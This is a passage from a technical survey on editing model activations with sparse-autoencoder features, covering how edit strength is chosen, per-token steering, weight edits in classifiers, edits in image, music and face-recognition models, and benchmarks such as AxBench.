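Editors can work only at layers for which they have a dictionary. Baker compared the available blocks of the image generator SDXL-Turbo and found the last downsampling block best for both removing and inserting objects, but gave no general method for choosing a block. Edit strengths also don't transfer between layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the coefficients that Khan and colleagues used had about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 as at layer 22, enough to make many answers incoherent.

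Many language-model experiments edit every token. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* adds the same vector at each position in the prompt and the answer, which changes shorter activations proportionally more. In one Qwen model, activations had an average length of 1,577 in the prompt and about 840 in the answer. A perpendicular vector of length 1,000 would lengthen a typical prompt activation by 18 per cent and a typical answer activation by 55 per cent.

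Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, edited only some of the generated tokens. Their vector v is a sum of decoder directions, scaled to length one. One of their rules adds it to the tokens whose activations project least onto the target direction, since the others already express the concept. Another rule, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It edits each token with probability

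p = p₀ + k₁s + k₂s̄

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here s is the amount by which the current token falls short of a target projection, and s̄ is a running average of recent shortfalls. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly each affects the decision, and p₀ controls the total number of edits. A long stretch of text that lacks the concept therefore gets more edits than a single token that lacks it.

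The tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In making text fearful or sad, editing about half the tokens with CLABS achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the effect of editing all of them. In a separate test, Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma away from toxic language and measured perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when they edited every token. It was 30.2 when they edited a random half of the tokens and 23.9 when they edited about half, chosen by CLABS.

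In images, the corresponding choice is which patches to edit. Baker's removal edit runs on every patch, but multiplication leaves patches without the selected features unchanged. SAeUron is more selective, skipping patches where a feature is no stronger than its average over all concepts. Insertion needs an explicit location, because addition would otherwise affect the whole picture. Baker uses the outline of an object already in the picture, so inserting a sandwich into a picture of bears means adding the sandwich features inside the bears' outline.

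### Choosing the strength

For a concept with several features, an editor can add α(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …), where the single strength α preserves the proportions of the concept weights. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives every direction the same coefficient. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) sets each selected feature to its own average over examples that the model had correctly detected, times a shared multiplier of one or two.

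Different features often need different strengths. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with the smaller dictionary, most of the features that Khan and colleagues tested needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5, while 12 of the 100 failed to reach the target even at 20. *Steering LLMs?* therefore chooses a strength for each feature in Gemma 2 9B, whereas the steering benchmark AxBench used one strength for all of them. Its candidate strengths ranged from 100 to 575. These can't be compared with Khan and colleagues' coefficients, because they are values the code entry is set to rather than amounts added to an activation. A reported strength is hard to interpret unless the operation, layer and scale are also given.

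More strength does not always produce more of the desired output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which steering raises each token's score in proportion to α, at a different rate for each token. A token's probability depends on its score relative to the others. Suppose tokens A, B and C start with probabilities of 1, 9 and 90 per cent, and one unit of strength raises their scores by 2, 1 and 0:

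| Strength α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% |

As the strength increases, token B first gains probability from C, then loses it to A. If A and B both belong to the target concept, a moderate strength makes concept tokens more likely while leaving some variety, but a high strength makes the model repeat A. In the simplified model, most tokens have such a peak, and unrelated tokens peak at lower strengths than concept tokens. The peak also depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every input. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models, using difference-of-averages vectors rather than dictionary features.

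The usual way to find a good strength is a *grid search*, generating outputs at several strengths and keeping the strength whose outputs score best. *Steering LLMs?* used 20 answers at each of 20 strengths, or 400 answers for every feature.

Shafran and colleagues searched over the size of the effect instead. They picked seven target values for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal and steered output probabilities, and adjusted the strength to reach each one. This makes features with very different scales easier to compare. They also tried subtracting each feature, since some features suppress a concept instead of promoting it. They generated eight texts for each target and sign, or 112 per feature, and kept the best result. The divergence measures only how much the output changed, so they also scored the texts to check whether it changed in the intended way.

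### Choosing the strength without generating outputs

ESSI avoids generating images during the search by testing edits on stored activations. Baker applied it to 20 kinds of object in SDXL-Turbo, using a public TopK dictionary. The method has four steps:

1. A segmentation model marks the patches that show the object in a set of generated images.
2. ESSI ranks features with SAeUron's normalised score, computed only on the marked patches. It then looks for the smallest set, up to 64 features, that lets a linear classifier recognise these patches with at least 95 per cent of the accuracy it has with the full code.
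3. Another linear classifier learns to recognise the object from the activations themselves. It can therefore detect parts of the object that the selected features miss.
4. ESSI applies the edit to stored activations from images it held out of training. It looks for the weakest strength at which this classifier still recognises the object in no more than 5 per cent of the patches where it did before.

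The removal edit replaces each selected code entry c with γmc, where m is the feature's average on images of the object and γ is the shared strength. Setting γ to 0 removes the features, and a negative γ pushes the activation in the opposite direction. For example, at γ = −2, an entry of 4 with an average of 0.5 becomes −4. ESSI searches for γ between −50 and 0 by repeatedly halving the range.

Baker compared this procedure with a grid search over seven strengths, for features selected by ESSI and by SAeUron. An image classifier judged the results:

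| Features | Strength chosen by | Target object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | Classifier on activations | 67.6% | 99.0% |
| ESSI | Grid search | 82.7% | 99.5% |
| SAeUron | Classifier on activations | 72.2% | 97.8% |
| SAeUron | Grid search | 93.7% | 98.3% |

Choosing the strength took about 104 billion arithmetic operations per object with the classifier and 30.6 quadrillion with the grid search for ESSI's features, roughly 300,000 times as many. The classifier method removed fewer objects, partly because it checks only the edited block, and later blocks or the text prompt can restore the object. For birds, the two percentages averaged 51 with the classifier method, about what leaving the images unedited would give, and 99.5 with the grid search. The grid search also had an advantage in this comparison because it optimised the same two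 measures on images in the same 50 styles.

To insert an object, ESSI adds the selected directions, each multiplied by its feature's average over the dictionary's training data. It uses the weakest strength that makes the classifier recognise the new object in at least 95 per cent of the patches inside the outline. The insertion score is the change in the image classifier's output for the new object, divided by the average change for the other 19. The score was 1.99 at this strength and 2.64 when Baker reused the grid-searched removal strength with its sign reversed. The score ignores the direction of the changes, so a high value alone doesn't prove the object appeared.

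### Writing the edit into the parameters

An edit to activations has to be repeated every time the network runs. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, instead changes the parameters once, in the last layer of an image classifier. Each class score there is a weighted sum of neurons, and SALVE rescales the weights:

new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 ± α|dⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of neuron j in the score for class i, dⱼ is the feature's entry for that neuron, and α is the strength of the edit. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign enhances it. The edit changes a neuron's weight more when that neuron contributes more to the feature.

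This edit differs from changing the feature's code entry. In the two-neuron example, suppressing d₂ with α = 1 multiplies the neurons' contributions by 0.4 and 0.2. The activation (2.7, 0.8) then affects the class scores as (1.08, 0.16) would have before, whereas zeroing d₂ gave (2.1, 0). SALVE uses the feature to select which neurons to rescale, but the rescaling also affects images that lack the feature. For example, the activation (2.1, 0), which contains no d₂, now acts like (0.84, 0).

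Flovik tested the method on ResNet-18 and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The autoencoder had no ReLU, so code entries could be negative. For each class, Flovik chose the feature with the largest average code entry, ignoring its sign. Suppressing the feature chosen for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero in both networks, with little effect on the other classes. ResNet-18 classified a photograph of a church and a golf ball as a church, but its prediction changed to golf ball when Flovik either suppressed the church feature or enhanced the golf-ball feature.

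Another feature in ResNet-18 responded to towers, including tall, old-fashioned petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise churches by features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chainsaws rose slightly, and enhancing the feature had the opposite effect. Flovik concludes that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chainsaws. But the edit also rescales neurons that other features use, which could produce the same pattern.

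SALVE also estimates how much suppression would bring a class score to zero for a particular image, leaving out the class's constant term:

critical α ≈ (sum of wᵢⱼxⱼ) / (sum of |dⱼ|wᵢⱼxⱼ)

For the activation (2.7, 0.8), with both weights equal to 1, this gives 3.5/2.26, or 1.55. The exact value is 1.67, because the second neuron's weight reaches zero at α = 1.25 and stays there. The estimate was reasonable for ResNet-18 but much too low for the vision transformer. The predicted class changes as soon as another class scores higher, which can happen well before the score reaches zero.

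The main practical difference from steering is that the edit is permanent. Flovik also suppressed classes by adding the same features' decoder directions to the activations and, separately, by adapting ROME, a method that computes a weight change from a single example. Both worked about as well as SALVE. At the last layer, the steering edit could also be made permanent, because adding a fixed vector to every activation changes each class score by a fixed amount, which can be added to the layer's bias terms instead.

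The results depended on the batch size used to train the classifier. When Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 on batches of 8 to 16 images, moderate strengths could suppress every class, but with batches of 64 to 128, only some classes could be fully suppressed. On CIFAR-100, more features were shared between classes, and strongly suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish also reduced accuracy on other classes. Steering with the same feature gave nearly the same pattern, so the main limitation there was probably the dictionary rather than the method of writing the edit back.

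## What happens to a concept when its weights change

### Weekdays in GPT-2 Large

Shafran and colleagues tested what the neurons shared by all the weekday features do, and what the neurons specific to each day do. They gave GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, the words "I think that", amplified one group of neurons at a time, and recorded how the *logit* of each day's name changed. A logit is the score a language model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. If one token's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

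| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all days | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuesday's own | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Thursday's own | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday's own | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sunday's own | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

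The shared neurons raised every day by 4.7 to 6.0. Sunday's own neurons raised Sunday by 2.6 and lowered every other day, which multiplied the odds of Sunday by about 20 relative to Monday and about 100 relative to Thursday. The other days' neurons followed the same pattern, except that Thursday's also raised Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's also raised Sunday by 0.7. Since these neurons belong to only one day's feature, the overlap must arise in what they add to the residual stream or in how later layers use it.

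Some of these neurons mainly suppress the other days. Tuesday's raised Tuesday by only 0.5 but lowered the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. Even the shared neurons raised Friday by 1.3 more than Sunday, which nearly quadrupled the ratio of Friday's probability to Sunday's.

Raising the whole Sunday feature would amplify both the neurons it shares with other days and those specific to Sunday. If the two effects added up, Sunday would gain 7.3, but Monday would also gain 5.4 and Friday 5.2. This would boost days in general, and Sunday most of all. To raise Sunday without raising the other days, an editor would have to change only the neurons specific to Sunday.

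Shafran and colleagues report this test for a single prompt. They only amplified neurons, so the test doesn't show the effect of removing the weekend part of the concept.

### Groups of features in CLIP

With images, people can see the result of an edit. An early example is *Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating, and Controlling CLIP With Sparse Autoencoders* (Daujotas, 2024). CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A picture's vector, called its embedding, describes the picture as a whole and has 1,280 numbers in the version Daujotas used. Some image generators, including Kandinsky 2.2, can produce images from these embeddings, so Daujotas could edit an embedding and generate the resulting image.

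The dictionary was a basic sparse autoencoder with 81,920 features, trained on the embeddings of 5 million varied images from the web. About 26 per cent of the features never activated. The average picture activated about 60, and several of these could represent nuances of the same thing, such as a cat. Adjusting them one at a time was awkward, so Daujotas sorted the active features of each picture into groups:

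1. Encode the picture, and keep the active features and their code entries.
2. Scale the features' directions to length one.
3. Use k-means clustering to sort the directions into k groups, giving features with larger code entries more influence. Repeat this for a range of values of k.
4. Choose the largest k for which the code entries in every group add up to at least a set threshold.

Suppose a picture of a leopard in a misty forest has code entries of 26 for leopard, 4 for spotted fur, 14 for fog, 3 for haze and 9 for branches. These add up to 56, so a threshold of 20 allows at most two groups, perhaps the animal (30) and its surroundings (26). With a threshold of 5, fog and haze (17) can separate from the branches (9), but fur (4) and haze (3) are each too small to form their own group. Daujotas found thresholds of 20 and 5 most useful.

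Each group then serves as a concept. Its weights are the code entries from that picture, and an editor can raise or lower them all at once. Lowering the features for fog gradually thinned the fog, while lowering those for an animal made it smaller until it disappeared. The animal probably shrank instead of turning transparent because the generator tends to produce plausible pictures, and a small animal is more plausible than a half-visible one.

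The evidence for these gradations is informal. Daujotas chose pictures that seemed likely to be interesting, not a random sample, and gave no success rate. The dictionary explained only 65 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, so the features did not capture much of what distinguishes one picture from another. The groups are also specific to each picture, so fog might be a separate group in one and part of a larger "forest" group in another.

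### Label, appearance and behaviour

Setting the fog group to zero immediately changes the concept's *label* from "leopard in fog" to "leopard", because the label describes only the features that remain. The *rendered appearance*, which is the picture a generator makes from the edited embedding, may still be misty. *Behaviour* is what the edited network itself does differently. CLIP's behaviour doesn't change here, because the embedding is its final output. The picture is evidence of how Kandinsky responds to the edit, not of a change in CLIP.

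A label can be wrong even when the features produce the right animal. A reader of the Daujotas post pointed out that a big cat described in the demonstration as a tiger was a leopard. The generated pictures had shown spotted or black cats and never striped ones.

An earlier post, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024), includes ratings of both. Daujotas used a larger dictionary of 163,840 features, about 58,000 of which ever activated. To preview a feature, Daujotas added it to a standard picture at 7.5 times the highest value it reached in the embeddings. A human reviewer judged that 88 per cent of 200 randomly chosen previews clearly showed the feature's effect. The failures tended to involve features for text or fine compression artefacts.

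Google's Gemini wrote the labels, using each feature's preview and the images that activated it most strongly. The reviewer rated 63 per cent of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great. In this dictionary, then, a feature's visual effect was often clear even if its label was poor. But the previews used exaggerated strengths, and a feature that is obvious at 7.5 times its usual maximum may have little visible effect at an ordinary level. Kulkarni and colleagues' later tests of labels against effects, described earlier, were less encouraging.

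### Edits inside an image generator

When activations are edited inside the generator, the picture is direct evidence of how the edited network behaves. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this in *One-Step is Enough* with SDXL Turbo, which turns noise into a picture in one to four steps. They trained a TopK dictionary of 5,120 features for each of four blocks in the network. Each block computes an update for every position in a 16 × 16 grid, and the edit adds a multiple of a feature's direction to that update. A user can draw a region by hand and add the feature only there.

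Surkov and colleagues trained the dictionaries on pictures made in a single step, but the features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original SDXL, a different model that takes 20 steps. At each step, the original SDXL makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and amplifies the difference between them. A feature added to both would partly cancel out, so the researchers added it to the prediction with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

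To measure the effects, Surkov and colleagues transferred features between two pictures made from the same noise and almost the same prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny". A segmentation model outlined the two animals. The researchers ranked the features by how much their share of the code differed between the animals, much as SAeUron does. Inside the outlines, they subtracted the top pig features and added the top bunny features, which produced an animal with traits of both. The number and strength of the transferred features control how closely the result resembles the bunny.

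The experiment covered 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour, material and style. One measure compared the edited picture with the original, and another compared it with the new prompt. For the same amount of change to the picture, editing features produced a better match to the new prompt than editing neurons or whole activations, in every category except deleting objects.

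Transferring whole activations was also highly effective, which makes sense because transferring every feature at its normal strength gives the same result apart from the reconstruction error. The advantage of the dictionary is that a user can transfer only part of the difference between two pictures.

What a feature changes in the picture also depends on its block. Most of the features selected for edits to colour, material, background and style came from the last of the four blocks, while most of those for objects, poses and other details came from the third. The middle block of the network had little effect on any category.

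### Edits to one word of a prompt

A written prompt can control intensity only coarsely, with phrases such as "a slight smile" or "a wide grin". In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) made this control continuous by editing the vectors that represent the prompt. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the output of T5, a text encoder that several image generators use. About 300 features are active for each token.

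To find the features for laughter, they compare "a woman" with "a woman laughing". For each feature, they take the highest code entry among the tokens of each prompt and calculate

ratio = highest entry with laughter / highest entry without laughter

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. A high ratio means that the feature is strong in the second prompt and nearly absent from the first. Kamenetsky and colleagues keep the features with the highest ratios and use their code entries in the second prompt as concept weights. They repeat this for 100 pairs of prompts written by GPT-5, and use singular value decomposition to extract the pattern of weights that the pairs have in common.

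The edit adds ω times this pattern to the code of one token, such as "woman", and decodes the result. In the published examples, raising ω gradually made a person laugh harder or look older. In a picture of two people, one edit could make the woman laugh while another made the man look older. The same weights worked in two generators, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, because both take T5's output as input.

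Kamenetsky and colleagues write that setting ω to zero recovers the original vector, but their formula gives the dictionary's reconstruction of that vector, since they don't add the reconstruction error back. Some of the change in an edited picture could therefore come from the reconstruction.

The strength of the edit also varies during generation. Early steps settle the layout of a picture and later ones fill in details, so the edit starts weak and grows exponentially up to a limit. In one example, weights from a single pair of prompts barely made a woman look angry. Weights from 100 pairs made her look angry but also altered her hair colour, necklace and dress. Adding the gradual schedule preserved the original details while keeping the angry expression.

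In a user study with 390 responses, participants saw three intensities of each edit from SAEdit and from one of four alternatives, all based on Flux. They preferred SAEdit overall in 70 to 93 per cent of the comparisons. Two of the alternatives were workarounds for Flux Kontext, a model with no built-in control over intensity. All the pictures showed people.

Some edits changed more than the chosen attribute. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the dictionary can't fully separate attributes that are connected in the generator. The edited vector may instead have represented a bearded woman correctly, and Flux may have produced a man because its training data included few bearded women. The picture alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

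### Edits to face templates

Face recognition lets researchers measure appearance and behaviour separately. A recognition system turns each photograph of a face into a *template*, a unit vector, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their templates are similar enough. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) edited these templates for four recognition models, using a dictionary of 8,192 features for each.

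A user describes an attribute in words, such as "bald person". CLIP then scores training photographs against several such descriptions, and SCOUT selects the 1,024 best and 1,024 worst matches. It looks for features that are active much more often in the first set than in the second. As a further check, CLIP must also recognise the attribute in at least 80 per cent of the 10,000 photographs that activate the feature most strongly. The edit then adds a single feature and restores the template's length:

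x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

To see the effect, Todorov and colleagues used a separate network to reconstruct a face from the edited template. CLIP then scored the attribute in the reconstruction from 0 to 1, using different descriptions from those used to select the feature. At α = 0.4, the average score for baldness rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the recognition model. For four other attributes, they repeated the test with a second, independently trained reconstruction network. The scores rose with both networks, though by different amounts, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one network.

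Their simplest measure of identity is the cosine similarity between the original and edited templates, which mostly reflects the strength of the edit, α. If the feature is perpendicular to the template, the similarity is 1/√(1 + α²), or 0.93 at α = 0.4 and 0.71 at α = 1, whichever feature the editor chose. The similarity therefore doesn't measure whether the edit altered the features that identify the person.

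Error rates are more informative. Todorov and colleagues set the matching threshold so that 1 per cent of pairs of different people wrongly matched, then counted how often two photographs of the same person failed to match. Without edits, 0.20 to 0.33 per cent of these same-person pairs failed, depending on the model. They then edited one template in each pair at α = 1, testing every feature in the dictionary. The failure rate averaged 0.41 to 0.43 per cent over all features, and the worst feature for each model raised it to between 0.63 and 0.73 per cent. Even strong edits rarely stopped the system from recognising someone. The published figures don't show whether edited templates match other people more often.

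Todorov and colleagues also compared SCOUT with two methods that edit a picture of the face and then compute a new template from it. Each cell gives the rise in the attribute's score, followed by the similarity to the original template:

| Attribute | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
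| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

These are the largest rises that at least a tenth of the tested combinations of image and model reached, so they don't describe a typical edit. SCOUT changed the template much less for a similar rise in three of the four attributes, but its similarity scores measure something different from those of the other methods. SCOUT's scores compare the two templates directly, without checking whether the reconstructed bald face would still pass as the same person. The other methods' scores include any damage done by generating the face image and extracting a template from it again.

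### Relative weights or the choice of features

SCOUT changes one feature at a time, so it doesn't have to set relative weights. When a concept has several features, an editor has to decide whether to weight them differently or equally. Geometry suggests that the choice of features usually matters more than their weights. For example, a concept might have weights of 5, 3 and 2 for dog, grass and leash, with the three directions assumed perpendicular for simplicity. The equal-weight vector has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the weighted one. Leaving out the dog feature, but keeping the correct weights for grass and leash, lowers the similarity to 0.58. The weights matter more if one feature dominates. With weights of 50, 3 and 2, the equal-weight vector has a similarity of only 0.63.

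The most direct experimental comparison comes from music. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, edited Ace-Step, a model that generates music from a text prompt. By swapping activations between prompts, they found that two of its 24 cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the music, largely control attributes such as instruments, tempo and genre. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of these two layers and ranked the features for each concept by

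score = m⁺ × log(1 + 1/m⁻)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the feature's average code entries with and without the concept. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The concept vector is the sum of the top features' directions, all with a weight of 1. Staniszewski and colleagues also tried weighting each feature by m⁺ or by its score, and rescaling these weights to have the same total as the equal weights.

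They measured how much of the concept each vector added for a given amount of change to the rest of the music, over a range of strengths. Higher numbers are better:

| Weights | Average of nine concepts | Acoustic guitar | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| m⁺ | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.074 |
| Score | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.092 |
| m⁺, rescaled | 0.137 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
| Score, rescaled | 0.131 | 0.160 | 0.108 |

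On average, unequal weights were no better than equal ones, but the results varied by concept. The rescaled m⁺ weights did better than equal weights for five concepts, including acoustic guitar, and worse for four, including violin. The test used only 20 prompts, so some of these differences may be noise.

Rescaling doesn't change the proportions of the features within a layer, so the improvement from 0.120 to 0.137 must come from the overall strength of the edit, or from its balance between the two layers or between generation steps. Comparing equal weights with the unscaled weights would wrongly suggest that the proportions did harm.

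Staniszewski and colleagues tried between 5 and 500 features per layer. The results varied widely for piano and the singer's gender, but hardly at all for mood and tempo. They used the same small set of prompts to choose the number of features and to compare the weights. If they chose the numbers using equal weights, as seems likely, the comparison was biased towards equal weights.

Other evidence is indirect. In SAEdit, adding or removing a few features by hand made some complicated edits cleaner, which again suggests that the selection matters. The NIFS method of Liu and colleagues reduces the weights of some features, but it also changes the selection, so its gains can't be attributed to the weights. Staniszewski and colleagues also tested a difference-of-averages vector, which contains every feature in proportion to its change. At the same two layers, this vector scored 0.104 and the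 equal-weight sum of selected features scored 0.118, a gap smaller than the reported uncertainty.

Equal weights should fail for a concept that several features represent jointly. In the earlier example of the days on a circle, each day combines the same three features in different proportions. Weights of (1, 1, 1) give the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day.

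## Testing whether an edit did what was intended

A good test of an edit checks that the intended content changed and everything else stayed the same. The first tests, on image classifiers, were more basic and checked whether the network uses the features at all.

### Image classifiers

Fel and colleagues ranked CRAFT's features by *Sobol indices*, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a system's inputs affect its output. They calculate the indices as follows:

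1. Multiply each code entry by its own random number between 0 and 1, so that every feature becomes weaker by a different amount.
2. Decode the result and let the rest of the network compute the class score.
3. Repeat this many times and measure how much the score varies.

The total Sobol index of feature i is

Sᵢ = (average variance of the score when only feature i varies) / (variance of the score when all features vary)

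where the average is over the possible settings of the other features. Suppose the score is 4m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers. The first feature then has an index of 16/17, or 0.94, and the second has 0.06. If the score is instead the product m₁m₂, because the network needs both features, each has an index of 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because the total index counts an interaction once for every feature involved.

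The index has no sign, so a feature that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it. The multipliers also never exceed 1, so the index measures only the effects of weakening a feature and is of little use to an editor who plans to triple a feature's strength.

To check the ranking, Fel and colleagues drew *deletion curves*, which show how the class score changes as the most important features are removed from the code. A better ranking gives a steeper drop. On more than 100,000 images, Sobol indices gave steeper curves than the gradient-based importance measure from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes and become noisier further from the output. The result isn't surprising, since computing the index and running the test both involve weakening features and recording the score, but an editor who removes features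 needs to predict this same effect on the score.

Other experiments tested whether the features help people understand the classifier. Participants studied images together with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each, and then had to guess its predictions on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had studied the images without explanations:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
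|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the first task, which involved a biased classifier, participants with CRAFT guessed 95.5 per cent of the classifier's predictions correctly by the last of three sessions, compared with 62.9 per cent for those without explanations. In the fox task, which involved complicated errors, no explanation helped, and participants who saw CRAFT's features did worse than those who saw none.

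Fel and colleagues also tested the narrower features that CRAFT gets by factorizing again at an earlier layer. Participants saw five image crops, one of which came from a different feature, and had to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70 per cent of the time with the original features and 75 per cent with the narrower ones. For other participants, the rates were 61 and 67 per cent. The difference was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

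A feature that does well on all these tests is readable and affects the prediction, but the tests don't check whether a particular edit has the effect that the feature's label suggests.

### AxBench

A steered language model produces open-ended text, so a single class score can't measure the effect of an edit. Researchers usually have a second language model, called a *judge model*, rate the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to compare sparse autoencoders with other ways of controlling a model. It tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer.

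AxBench has two tasks. In *concept detection*, a method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the latter are deliberately difficult, such as texts that use a related word in another sense. In *steering*, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. The judge gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept score measures how well the answer includes the concept.
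- The instruct score measures how well it relates to the instruction.
- The fluency score measures how fluent it is.

The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero. A later paper, *Steering LLMs?*, includes an example of each case. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" feature amplified, the model was asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, and described Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall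 score was 0.

The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83 per cent of the answers scored zero on one of the three scales.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best and reported its score on five others. The detection scores in the table are the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Both averages cover all four layers:

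| Method | Detection, average | Steering, average | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
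| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples and uses it for both detection and steering.

The sparse autoencoders did much worse than prompting and slightly worse than the difference of averages. The difference of averages beat them on 59 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half a win, but on only 52 per cent at layer 31 of the larger model. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, so a feature's response to a concept is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

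The concepts came from automatically written labels for the autoencoders' own features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader meanings, and that they account for some of the poor performance. The other trained methods learned from 144 examples of each concept, or from only the positive half. A user would have to collect or generate these examples.

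### Selecting features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. They measured each feature's effect with an *output score*:

1. Apply the model's final output step directly to the feature's decoder direction, and list the 20 tokens that it promotes most.
2. Give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature's code entry by ten times the largest entry in the code.
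3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next token, and multiply its probability by (1 − rank / vocabulary size).
4. Subtract the same quantity without the edit.

A token near the top of the ranking has a multiplier close to 1, so the score is roughly how much the edit raises the probability of the highest-ranked listed token. An *input score* instead measures how often the tokens that activate the feature are on the same list.

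A feature's input and output scores can differ widely. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "hair".

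In random samples from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and features with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Few features had high scores on both. Steering worked better with features that had high output scores, even among later-layer features alone. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, steered texts contained 1.1 to 1.4 of the listed tokens on average, up from 0.5 or 0.6. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. This test is partly circular, because it counts the same 20 tokens that the output score uses.

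AxBench is a more independent test, since its judge compares the text with the concept's description. Arad and colleagues ran it on Gemma 2 9B:

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

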